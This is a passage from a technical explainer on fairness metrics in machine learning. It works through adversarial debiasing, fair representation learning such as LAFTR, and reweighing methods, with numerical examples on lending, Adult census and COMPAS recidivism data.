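An equalized odds adversary can receive the label and still miss unequal error rates. Take the bank's other model, which satisfies demographic parity with equal base rates. Its true positive rates are 0.7 for group A = 0 and 0.6 for group A = 1, and its false positive rates are 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression that adds a term for the prediction to a term for the label:

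P(A = 1) = σ(b + uŶ + vY),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and b, u and v are the adversary's weights. The model approves 40 people from each group, and each group has 50 repayers.

Without Ŷ, the adversary's best prediction is 0.5 for everyone, because the groups are balanced among both repayers and defaulters. Giving Ŷ a small weight u would lower the loss only if one group had more approvals than the other, but the approvals contribute 40 × 0.5 from group A = 1 and 40 × (−0.5) from group A = 0, which add up to zero. The loss of a logistic regression is convex in its weights, so larger changes can't lower it either. The adversary's loss stays at 1 bit, which equals H(A|Y), and it detects no violation.

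The next table compares its estimates with the true shares. The last column is for an adversary that multiplies the prediction by the label, as Zhang and colleagues' adversary does.

| Outcome and decision | People, A = 0 | People, A = 1 | True share with A = 1 | Added terms | Multiplied terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved | 35 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Repaid, refused | 15 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
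| Defaulted, approved | 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Defaulted, refused | 45 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Among repayers, approved applicants are less likely than rejected ones to belong to group A = 1, but among defaulters they are more likely to. An adversary with a single weight for approval applies the same weight to repayers and defaulters, so the two effects cancel.

The cancellation doesn't require equal base rates. Let π₁ be the share of people with a positive label who belong to group A = 1, and π₀ the same share among people with a negative label. The additive adversary ignores Ŷ whenever

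P(Y = 1) × π₁(1 − π₁) × (TPR gap) + P(Y = 0) × π₀(1 − π₀) × (FPR gap) = 0,

where each gap is the rate for group A = 1 minus the rate for group A = 0. In the Adult test data the multipliers are about 0.031 for the TPR gap and 0.181 for the FPR gap. A 6-point gap in true positive rates would therefore go undetected if the false positive rates differed by about 1 point in the opposite direction. This is worse than an occasional blind spot, because the training looks for ways to raise the adversary's loss. The predictor can do so by widening one gap until it offsets the other.

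Penalties on the difference between groups' average predictions have a similar weakness. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) notes that equal averages are necessary for demographic parity but don't guarantee it, since two groups can have the same average score and different score distributions.

An adversary with a hidden layer can take the prediction and the label as separate inputs because it can learn their product. The designer has to supply that product to a logistic adversary.

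### The features Zhang and colleagues used

For the Adult experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary close to a logistic regression and built the products in. They first sharpened the predictor's score ŷ:

s = σ((1 + |c|) × logit(ŷ)),

where the adversary learns c. If c = 0, s is just the score. As c grows, scores above 0.5 move towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. With c = 9, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The adversary can thus approximate the final decision while the gradients still work. The added 1 prevents it from multiplying the logit by zero and ignoring the prediction altogether, which could be a hard state for the training to leave.

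The adversary then receives three features, [s, sY, s(1 − Y)]. For someone with Y = 1 they are s, s and 0, and for someone with Y = 0 they are s, 0 and s. The adversary can therefore give the prediction a different weight for each label value, which prevents the cancellation. In the bank example, its loss falls to 0.992 bits. The best possible adversary would reach 0.989, so this adversary detects about two thirds of the leak.

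The three features miss the rest because they include no term for Y alone. (The first is also redundant, since it is the sum of the other two.) When s is close to zero, so are all three features, and the adversary must give nearly the same answer for refused repayers and refused defaulters. This matters more when base rates differ. Suppose the bank in the original example, with base rates of 0.4 and 0.6, achieves equalized odds with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.15 in both groups. An adversary that made full use of the label would have a loss of 0.971 bits, which no predictor could raise. An adversary limited to the three features, with s at exactly 0 or 1, would have a loss of 0.982 bits. The predictor could raise that loss to 1 bit by giving up equalized odds for equal selection rates and equal repayment rates among approved applicants.

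When decisions are sharp, these features therefore push the predictor towards demographic parity. The effect should be weaker for mid-range scores, where the products still contain some information about the label. Adding Y as a separate feature fixes the problem, because a logistic adversary with s, Y and sY can represent every combination of decision and label.

### Keeping the training stable

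Zhang and colleagues found that the finished models in their early runs were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They attributed this to local minima, which are states that no small change improves, although a better state exists elsewhere. The missing label term may also have contributed.

Their remedy was to set α to √t, where t is the number of training steps so far, and to make the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. Between step 100 and step 10,000, α rises from 10 to 100 while the step size falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. The fairness term becomes more important relative to the task, but its effect on each step, which depends on α times the step size, falls by a factor of ten. Without that decrease, a growing α could make the weights diverge.

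Shrinking the step size also helps compensate for a gap in the update rule. When h is exactly zero, the projection is defined as zero, so the next step follows only the task gradient and can bring back some of the disparity that training has just removed. Smaller steps late in training limit how much of it returns.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues called the method "hard to get right and often touchy". Part of the difficulty is that the predictor can change faster than the adversary learns. Suppose the adversary has learned that high scores indicate men. The predictor can raise the adversary's loss by giving women higher scores than men, which reverses the disparity without removing it, and the adversary then has to learn the new pattern. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* therefore recommends several adversary steps for each predictor step, to keep the adversary nearly up to date.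 *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) adds a direct penalty on the difference between groups' average prices, because a retailer whose training fails to converge could otherwise violate fairness rules.

In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) instead train the adversary to tell real group memberships from fake ones. They draw a fake membership Ã for each person at random, using the group probabilities for that person's label. At the bank, a repayer would receive Ã = 1 with probability 0.6 and a defaulter with probability 0.4. The fake attribute satisfies equalized odds by construction, because the draw depends only on the label, not on the prediction. The adversary sees the prediction, the label and either the real or the fake attribute. If equalized odds holds, it can't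 exceed 50 percent accuracy, whatever the base rates are, which is a simpler stopping point than H(A|Y). Training can still be unstable, so Romano and colleagues add a penalty on differences in covariance.

They also used the fake attributes to build a statistical test that works on any trained model. On two datasets with numerical outcomes, medical usage and violent crime rates, ordinary models had small p-values, indicating a violation of equalized odds. Models trained with Zhang and colleagues' adversary had p-values spread between 0 and 1 over 20 random splits of the data, as expected if equalized odds roughly held. So an adversary that receives the label can work for numerical predictions as well as yes-or-no ones, at least with careful tuning.

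Some researchers drop the adversary and calculate the leak from counts of predictions, labels and groups in each training batch. *MIFair* (2026) does this partly because an imperfect adversary underestimates the leak, as the additive one did for the bank. Xu also uses counts and shows that they overestimate the leak. With two groups, two labels and two decisions, the expected overestimate is about 1.44/n bits for a large batch of n people. For n = 200 that is 0.007 bits, more than half the true leak of 0.011 bits in the bank's second model, so counting needs large batches.

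Xu's experiments suggest that an adversary that predicts the group from the model's prediction and the label works worst when the allowed equalized odds gap is small. On the Adult data, Xu drew decisions at random according to the predicted probabilities and limited the gap, measured as the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates, to 0.01. The best model trained with this adversary had an AUC of 0.51, little better than chance. Romano and colleagues' method, whose adversary also receives the label, scored 0.74, and the count-based penalty scored 0.79. With ordinary thresholds and a limit of 0.05, all three scored between 0.80 and 0.82. The group-predicting adversary also did well on a census dataset of 575,989 people with 20 occupations and nine racial groups.

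### Both adversaries on the same recidivism data

If the label input matters as much as the theory implies, training with and without it on the same data should give different models. The experiments in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Wadsworth, Vera and Piech, 2018) allow this comparison. The models predicted reoffending from Broward County records published by ProPublica, with 8,230 people for training and 2,213 for testing, all Black or white. The adversary received only the predictor's logit for demographic parity, and both the logit and the true outcome for equalized odds. Both adversaries had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could learn products of their inputs. Wadsworth and colleagues simplified the update by subtracting the adversary's loss from the predictor's, with α = 1 and no projection.

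They published figures only for the adversary that received the logit alone.

| | COMPAS | Network without adversary | Network with logit-only adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in high-risk rate | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Difference in false positive rate | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Difference in false negative rate | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

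The parity adversary brought selection rates within 2 points of each other, as intended. It also nearly equalized the error rates, although it never received the outcomes. The debiased network had a slightly lower AUC and somewhat worse calibration than COMPAS. The network without an adversary relied mostly on age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, while the debiased one relied on a wider range of features.

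The error rates came out nearly equal because the metrics conflict only mildly in these data. If base rates resembled the 51 and 39 percent in ProPublica's analysis, gaps of 0.02 on both metrics would limit TPR − FPR to 0.04/0.12, or about 0.33. Rounding could hide another 0.005 in each gap, which would raise the limit to 0.42. A model that is right 70 percent of the time in both label classes has a TPR − FPR of 0.40. The network could come close to satisfying both metrics, but only because it was a fairly weak predictor and the base rates were not far apart. On the Adult data, where base rates differ by 19 points, the same gaps would limit TPR − FPR to about 0.21, less than half of what Zhang and colleagues' debiased model achieved. With a parity adversary, a model trained on Adult would lose either equal error rates or much of its predictive power.

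## What changes when the adversary reads a learned representation?

Wadsworth and colleagues used an adversary to correct one model trained on recidivism data. A court that also wanted to predict missed hearings from the same records would have to repeat the adversarial training for a second model. Having the adversary read the *representation*, R, instead of the score avoids this. R is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's record on the way to a prediction. Other people can then build models on R, and those models keep whatever independence from A the training achieved.

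### What later classifiers inherit

If the representation R is independent of the protected attribute A, so is anything computed from R alone, and every classifier built on R satisfies demographic parity, whatever label it predicts. If R is independent of A *given Y*, every classifier built on R satisfies equalized odds, but only for the label Y used in training. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove both statements in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* for classifiers that don't use A themselves. A lender who sets a different threshold for each group, or combines R with other data, loses the guarantee.

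A representation that satisfies equalized odds for one label can violate it for another. Suppose the bank's R is 1 for people who repaid and 0 for people who defaulted. R is constant within each value of Y, so it is independent of A given Y. Now the bank's marketing team uses R to predict who owns a car, and car ownership is unrelated to repayment in both groups. The repayment rate is 40 percent in group A = 0 and 60 percent in group A = 1, so a classifier that selects everyone with R = 1 selects 40 percent of the car owners in the first group and 60 percent in the second, a 20-point difference in true positive rates.

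Better training can't remove this limit. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that if R allows perfect prediction of two different labels, its classifiers can all satisfy equalized odds for both labels only if the groups have equal base rates on both. The formula that links selection rates to base rates gives a short proof. Call the labels Y₁ and Y₂, with base rates p₁ and p₂ in a given group. Since R predicts Y₁ perfectly, Y₁ is itself a decision that someone could compute from R, so it must have equal error rates across groups when measured against Y₂. The same holds for Y₂ measured against Y₁. Therefore

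p₁ = a + b × p₂ and p₂ = c + d × p₁,

where a, b, c and d depend only on error rates and so are the same in both groups. Unless the two labels are identical or exact opposites, these equations have only one solution, and both groups must share it. The theorem assumes perfect prediction, which leaves some room for representations that predict both labels only moderately well.

Demographic parity carries over to any label, but not to any population. Lechner and colleagues show that for any decision rule that doesn't treat everyone alike, some population produces a parity gap above 0.9. It contains only people whom the rule approves from one group and only people whom it refuses from the other. That is an extreme case, but an ordinary change in base rates is enough to open a gap. Within a group with base rate p, the distribution of R is

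p × P(R | Y = 1, A) + (1 − p) × P(R | Y = 0, A).

If p changes in one group, the mixture changes and the groups no longer match. Equalized odds still holds because it compares the two components separately. Parikh and colleagues trained representations on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with three quarters of one group's positive examples removed. When R was trained to be independent of A, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. When R was trained to be independent of A given Y, the equalized odds gap stayed low, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

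### The first design and the choice of training examples

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, introduced the design for fairness, building on work that used adversaries to make models transfer between domains. An *encoder* turns a person's record into R. A *decoder* tries to reconstruct the record from R, a classifier predicts Y from R, and an adversary predicts A from R. The encoder, decoder and classifier minimize

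λ_rec × reconstruction error + λ_adv × adversary's success + λ_pred × prediction error,

where the λs are weights that the designer chooses, while the adversary maximizes its success. Without the first and third terms, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same R. The reconstruction term also keeps information that a later task may need, so a designer who wants R for a single task can set λ_rec to zero. Edwards and Storkey saw a practical benefit in this division of labour, because one organisation can make the representation fair and another can build the most accurate model it can.

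"Censoring Representations with an Adversary" trains a representation against an adversary that is not given the label, so the training targets demographic parity. The paper compares this design with an earlier method that represents people by their membership of clusters, scoring each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, the adversarial design scored higher at every value of t tested between 0 and 3. On about 100,000 US hospital records, where the models predicted readmission and race was the protected attribute, its advantage was statistically significant up to a t of about 2.

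In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) kept the learned representation as the adversary's input but changed which people they trained the adversary on. Training it only on people with one label value targets equal opportunity, as it does when the adversary reads the score.

One experiment on the Adult data used 2,000 training examples for the adversary. Without an adversary, the model had an accuracy of 82.3 percent, a demographic parity gap of 0.19, a true positive rate gap of 0.06 and a false positive rate gap of 0.11. Training the adversary on high earners reduced the true positive rate gap most, and training it on low earners reduced the false positive rate gap most. A sample with equal numbers of high and low earners reduced all three gaps.

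About two thirds of the people in the data are men. Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than training it on a random sample, and the results varied less over ten runs, but accuracy fell further. In most cases 500 examples, or 1.5 percent of the training data, had a clear effect, which helps an organisation that can learn the protected attribute of only a few people.

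Balancing the labels in the sample changes the metric, but balancing the sexes doesn't, because demographic parity compares rates within each sex. Beutel and colleagues associate a sample containing both labels with demographic parity, but this holds only if the sample preserves each group's base rate. If half the men and half the women in the sample are high earners, the selection rate in each group is (TPR + FPR)/2. A perfect predictor would select half of each group, so the adversary would detect no difference between the groups, although the predictor's parity gap in the population is 19 points. Training on such a sample pushes the groups towards equal sums of TPR and FPR. A model can meet that condition by satisfying equalized odds, or by having a TPR gap and an FPR gap that cancel.

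### LAFTR and its guarantees

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, gave the adversary a different measure of success for each fairness metric and proved what each one guarantees. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to companies that build predictors. The owner wants a guarantee that covers both buyers who care only about accuracy and buyers who may want to discriminate. Their method, LAFTR, uses the same four parts as Edwards and Storkey's design. The encoder may also receive A. The decoder always does, so R doesn't need to carry A for the decoder to reconstruct the record.

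For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

(share of group 0 guessed correctly) + (share of group 1 guessed correctly) − 1.

An adversary that learns nothing from R scores 0, and one that always guesses correctly scores 1. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y. Its score is the sum of the shares it guesses correctly in four cells, one for each combination of group and label, minus 2. For equal opportunity, only the two cells with the chosen label value count. Every group or cell has the same weight, however few people it contains.

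Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's parity score is at least as large as the parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on R. Suppose a classifier selects group 1 more often than group 0. An adversary can copy it, guessing group 1 for everyone selected and group 0 for everyone else. Its score is then

(1 − selection rate of group 0) + (selection rate of group 1) − 1,

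which equals the parity gap. If the classifier favours group 0, the adversary reverses its guesses. The best adversary does at least as well as this copy, so pushing its score down to 0.05 limits every later classifier to a parity gap of 0.05. For the bank's original model, the copy scores 0.66 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.24, which is the model's parity gap.

The proof for equalized odds applies the same trick within each label value. An adversary that copies the classifier scores 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10 among the bank's repayers and 0.90 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.15 among defaulters. These add up to 0.25, the sum of the two error-rate gaps. The gaps add up even when they run in opposite directions, because the adversary knows the label and can copy the classifier for repayers and reverse it for defaulters.

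These copies use only the classifier's decisions and, for equalized odds, the labels. Madras and colleagues point out that if the adversary receives nothing else, the best one's score equals the gap, and training against it amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty. An adversary that reads R can score higher, because R may contain information about A that the current classifier ignores. The practical reason to let the adversary read R is that a later classifier could use that information.

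This guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, and *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may recover information that a weaker one missed. A data owner should therefore train new, larger models to predict A from the finished R before relying on the guarantee.

### Unequal group sizes and cross-entropy

Edwards and Storkey trained their adversary with cross-entropy, which averages over people. Madras and colleagues argue that this average is misleading when one group is much larger, and they illustrate this with a one-bit representation. The counts per 1,000 people are as follows.

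| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| R = 1 | 30 | 20 |

A classifier that selects everyone with R = 1 selects 3 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1. An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns that someone with R = 1 has a 40 percent chance of belonging to group 1. That is below one half, so it predicts group 0 for everyone, and its LAFTR score is 0. An adversary trained on the LAFTR score predicts group 1 whenever R = 1 and scores 920/950 + 20/50 − 1 = 0.37.

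The cross-entropy adversary does detect the difference in this example. Its estimates change with R, which lowers its loss by about 0.046 bits. The drop is small because so few people belong to group 1 that even a 37-point gap barely affects the average. If the groups were the same size and their selection rates stayed the same, the drop would be about 0.166 bits. Giving both groups equal total weight would therefore correct the imbalance while keeping cross-entropy. This may partly explain why balanced samples helped Beutel and colleagues.

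### LAFTR on the Adult and health data

To test whether the choice of objective matters, Madras and colleagues trained encoders on the Adult data with each of the three scores. They then froze each encoder, trained a new classifier on R with no fairness constraint, as a buyer indifferent to fairness would, and measured all three gaps. When a metric's gap had to be small, the objective designed for that metric usually gave the highest accuracy. At larger gaps the ranking of the objectives was inconsistent, which they attribute to unstable training.

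Their second experiment tested R on new labels. It used insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder for equalized odds on one label, whether a patient had a nonzero Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from a patient's other illnesses. They kept the reconstruction term and dropped the prediction term, so that R would keep information useful for new tasks. New classifiers then used the frozen R to predict ten other labels, each recording whether the patient had made a claim for a particular type of condition.

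The averages below are calculated from the published gaps for the ten tasks. Each gap is the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates.

| Source of the representation | Average equalized odds gap | Tasks on which it was fairest |
|---|---|---|
| None, trained directly on the new label | 0.26 | 0 |
| Ordinary network | 0.24 | 1 |
| Network with a fairness penalty | 0.23 | 1 |
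| Adversary reading output and label | 0.25 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 7 |

The fairness penalty and the output-reading adversary hardly helped on new tasks, as the theory suggests, because neither constrains what else R contains. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transferred representations, but its gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and in one of its seven wins the gap was 0.019 against 0.020. Because LAFTR was trained on the Charlson label, no theorem guaranteed equalized odds on the new labels. R still contained some information about age. A separate network predicted the age group from R correctly for 76.1 percent of patients, compared with about 74 percent for always guessing the larger group.

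*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) repeated this kind of test with newer methods and reported less favorable results. They varied greatly between tasks and were much worse when the new label had little correlation with the training label. On some health tasks, the supposedly fair representations produced larger parity gaps than an ordinary model. If R had been independent of A, the parity gap would have been zero on every task. The methods must therefore have left information about A in R, which a developer who tests only the training label would not discover.

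### Separate treatment of each label

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) trains one adversary on people with Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1. Each adversary minimizes its *balanced error*, the sum of its error rates on the two groups, which gives a small group as much influence as a large one. In practice, each adversary minimizes cross-entropy with each group weighted by the inverse of its frequency. If neither adversary can predict A from R better than chance, R is independent of A given Y.

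They use balanced error for the main prediction as well, adding the false positive and false negative rates instead of counting mistakes. The purpose is *accuracy parity*, an equal overall share of wrong predictions in each group. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee this. When it holds exactly,

difference in overall error = difference in base rates × |FPR − FNR|,

where FNR is the false negative rate. Zhang and colleagues' debiased Adult model shows the effect. Its false positive and false negative rates were nearly equal for men and women, yet it was wrong about 18 percent of men and 11 percent of women, because more of the men were high earners and it often missed high earners.

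On the Adult data, Zhao and colleagues' full method nearly eliminated the difference in overall error between groups, which stayed around 0.12 with every other method they tried. It also made more mistakes in total, because only a quarter of the people are high earners and balanced error gives mistakes about them the same total weight as mistakes about everyone else. On the COMPAS data, where 47 percent of defendants reoffended, the full method had the best trade-off between fairness and errors. A variant that used balanced error only for the adversaries reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the separate adversaries and cross-entropy. Madras and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy therefore seems to apply to its usual weighting rather than to the loss itself.

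Using a separate adversary for each label becomes cumbersome when there are many labels. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) instead uses one adversary with a shared layer and an extra layer for each label. For a person with label 3, the adversary adds the outputs of the shared layer and the third extra layer, then predicts the group from the sum. It can learn patterns common to all labels as well as patterns specific to one.

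The tests used two text datasets. In the first, the model classified tweets as happy or sad, and the groups were tweets resembling African American English and those resembling Standard American English. In the training data, 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second were happy, a deliberately large difference in base rates. In the second dataset, the model predicted which of 28 professions a biography described, and the groups combined gender with economic status. The fairness score is 100 minus a combined measure of the true positive rate gaps over all labels, in percentage points. Each row shows the fairest model that lost at most 5 percent of accuracy on separate development data.

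| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Reads R | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Reads R with Y appended | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and label-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

On both datasets, Han and colleagues' design beat the adversary that read only R. It was also steadier on the tweets, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs, compared with 10.1 for the R-only adversary. A larger adversary without the label was less fair than theirs, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement. The comparison with one adversary per label is much closer than they suggest. Separate adversaries were fairer on the biographies at this accuracy limit, and the difference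 of 1.8 points is within the variation between runs.

Appending the label Y helped little on the tweets and reduced fairness on the biographies, even though the adversary had hidden layers and could in principle have learned how Y interacts with R. Building the interaction into the adversary is therefore safer than relying on the adversary to learn it during training.

Balancing the groups when training the adversary didn't help here, unlike in Beutel and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Han and colleagues applied the balanced weights only while training the adversary to recognize groups. When they trained the encoder to defeat the adversary, every example had equal weight again, so the larger groups still had the most influence on what the encoder removed. Beutel and colleagues trained the encoder on the balanced sample too.

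### Should a representation hide the group at all?

Researchers have also looked for representations without training an adversary. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) proposes a theoretical design that maximizes the information R contains about the label, while keeping the conditional mutual information I(R; A|Y) at zero and limiting the information R contains about the original record. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees on several metrics for unknown tasks, which become exact only where the impossibility theorem does not restrict them.

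Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) question the goal of learning fair representations. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, they prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They doubt that it suits settings where accuracy is critical, and they ask researchers to identify the source of bias in a dataset before choosing a method.

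Parikh and colleagues object most strongly to making R independent of A. They compared this with making R independent of A given Y, on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Most of the well-known methods failed to remove the group information, so their main experiments used *normalizing flows*, reversible networks that let researchers calculate how far apart the groups' representations are. They removed half the positive examples from one group to widen the differences in base rates. Each cell gives the demographic parity gap, then the equalized odds gap.

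| Data | Ordinary training | R independent of A | R independent of A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40, 0.28 | 0.04, 0.40 | 0.17, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.40, 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.21, 0.15 | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.02 |
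| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.13, 0.09 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.01 |

Training for independence from A brought the parity gap to 0.05 or less on all seven tasks, but it widened the equalized odds gap on four of them. On the Dutch census data, the model's error rates went from nearly equal to very unequal. Training for independence given Y produced the smaller equalized odds gap on six tasks. The exception was Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 records in the relevant cell.

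Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should generally avoid independence from A when base rates differ. Their results support this for developers who want equal error rates, although on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, training for parity also reduced the equalized odds gap, much as it did in Wadsworth and colleagues' experiment. For developers who want demographic parity, independence from A worked as the theory predicts. Even after this training, separate models could still predict the group from R, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and a little above 0.6 on the X-rays.

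Independence given Y also has a drawback, because a single label can cover very different cases. Suppose women with a disease tend to reach hospital later than men and are more severely ill when they arrive. Training must give sick women and sick men the same distribution of R, so it may assign a severely ill woman the same value as a moderately ill man. A classifier built on R could still detect the disease equally often in both groups. But a hospital that ranked patients by R to decide whom to treat first would give this woman and this man the same priority, although she is sicker.

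## How does the metric change the reweighting or repair of training data?

Changing the training data instead of the training procedure also works for models that don't learn by gradient steps, such as decision trees. *Reweighing*, the best-known method of this kind, weights examples so that positive labels are equally common in every group, and so aims at demographic parity. Weights meant for equalized odds are different, though the two schemes are more similar than you might expect from their targets.

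### Reweighing for demographic parity

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive outcomes. Applied to a model's predictions, this is the demographic parity gap, and they apply it to the labels in the training data as well. They reason that a model trained on labels with no gap will probably make predictions with a small one. To remove the gap without altering any label, they give each example the weight

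w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of the data that people in group a with label y would make up if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. During training, the weight multiplies the example's loss, so an example with a weight of 2 counts twice.

The Adult test counts from Zhang and colleagues can illustrate the calculation, although a real project would compute the weights from its training data. Of the 16,281 people, 3,846 (23.6 percent) are high earners. If income were independent of sex, about 1,281 of the 5,421 women would be high earners, but only 590 are. Each of those 590 women therefore gets a weight of 1,281/590, or 2.17.

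| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high earners | 590 | 2.17 | 1,281 |
| Women, others | 4,831 | 0.86 | 4,140 |
| Men, high earners | 3,256 | 0.79 | 2,565 |
| Men, others | 7,604 | 1.09 | 8,295 |

High earners now make up 23.6 percent of both the weighted women and the weighted men. The size of each group and the overall share of high earners stay the same.

### Why the predictions can still differ

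Reweighting makes base rates equal in the training data, but they still differ among the people the model later makes decisions about. An informative model with equal error rates therefore satisfies demographic parity only in the weighted data.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out what the weights do to a logistic regression that includes the group as a feature. They shift each group's estimated log-odds by

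logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). On the Adult counts, this multiplies women's estimated odds of high earnings by 2.53 and men's by 0.72. Using a cut-off of 0.5 in the reweighed model is then the same as using cut-offs of 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men in the ordinary model. These cut-offs depend only on the base rates, and nothing in the calculation makes equal shares of women and men exceed them. The result assumes a large sample and a correctly specified model. A model that doesn't receive the group can only approximate the shift through proxies.

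Ionescu and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 people each, repeating every setting 3,000 times. In the settings with unequal base rates, 10 percent of one group had a medical condition, compared with 7 or 13.5 percent of the other. Reweighing a logistic regression cut the parity gap by only about half, from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points in the 7 percent setting and from 4.1 to 2.1 in the 13.5 percent setting. It cut the difference in false negative rates much more, from 15.8 to 2.6 points and from 10.3 to 2.1, respectively. The remaining parity gap is about what the difference in base rates would produce. In the 13.5 percent setting, TPR − FPR was roughly 0.6 after reweighing, and multiplying that by the 3.5-point difference in base rates gives 2.1 points.

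Much of this improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group made up a fifth of the population, its false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This rise accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing between the groups. Reweighing shifts a small group more because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the rise in missed cases. With a decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates differed by only 0.3 points before reweighing and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward.

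### FairBalance and equalized odds

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, designed weights for equalized odds. Each example gets the size of its group divided by the number of people in the group with the same label:

w(a, y) = N(A = a) / N(A = a, Y = y).

This is the reweighing weight divided by P(Y = y), the overall share of people with that label. FairBalance therefore does what reweighing does and also balances the labels, giving positive examples half of each group's total weight. Halving the weights makes them average 1, which allows a direct comparison.

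| | Reweighing | FairBalance | FairBalance, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high earners | 2.17 | 9.19 | 4.59 |
| Women, others | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Men, high earners | 0.79 | 3.34 | 1.67 |
| Men, others | 1.09 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| Weighted share of high earners in each sex | 23.6% | 50% | 50% |

The argument for these weights starts from a property of logistic regression. When training finishes, the weighted errors in the whole dataset add up to zero. Yu and colleagues assume that they also add up to zero within each group. With FairBalance's weights, it follows that in every group

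average score of positives + average score of negatives = 1.

These two averages are the true and false positive rates computed from scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their sum is the same in every group, so the *average odds difference* (half the TPR gap plus half the FPR gap) is zero on the training data.

That is weaker than equalized odds, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, the bank's second model, which had equal selection rates, has an average odds difference of zero even though its error rates were unequal.

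The argument also assumes that the labels are correct and that the errors cancel within each group. The errors cancel automatically if an unpenalized regression has a separate indicator for every group. They may not cancel if the model has one indicator for sex and another for race, while the team compares all four combinations. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is why the score-based difference stayed slightly above zero on their Adult, COMPAS and German credit training data.

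They also prove that a model of this kind can equalize average scores within each label only if the weighted base rates are equal across groups. Reweighing meets this condition too. In both schemes, the ratio of positive to negative weights is 3.5 times as high for women as for men.

The remaining difference is clearer in an ideal case where high-earning women and high-earning men have the same distribution of features, and so do the other women and men. A correctly specified model trained with FairBalance then predicts high earnings for anyone whose features are more common among high earners than among others. One trained with reweighing does so only when those features are more than 3.2 times as common. Each model applies the same cut-off to both sexes, so both satisfy equalized odds. FairBalance's cut-off gives the largest possible TPR − FPR, and hence the largest parity gap in percentage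 points. Reweighing does not achieve parity either, but it leaves a smaller gap.

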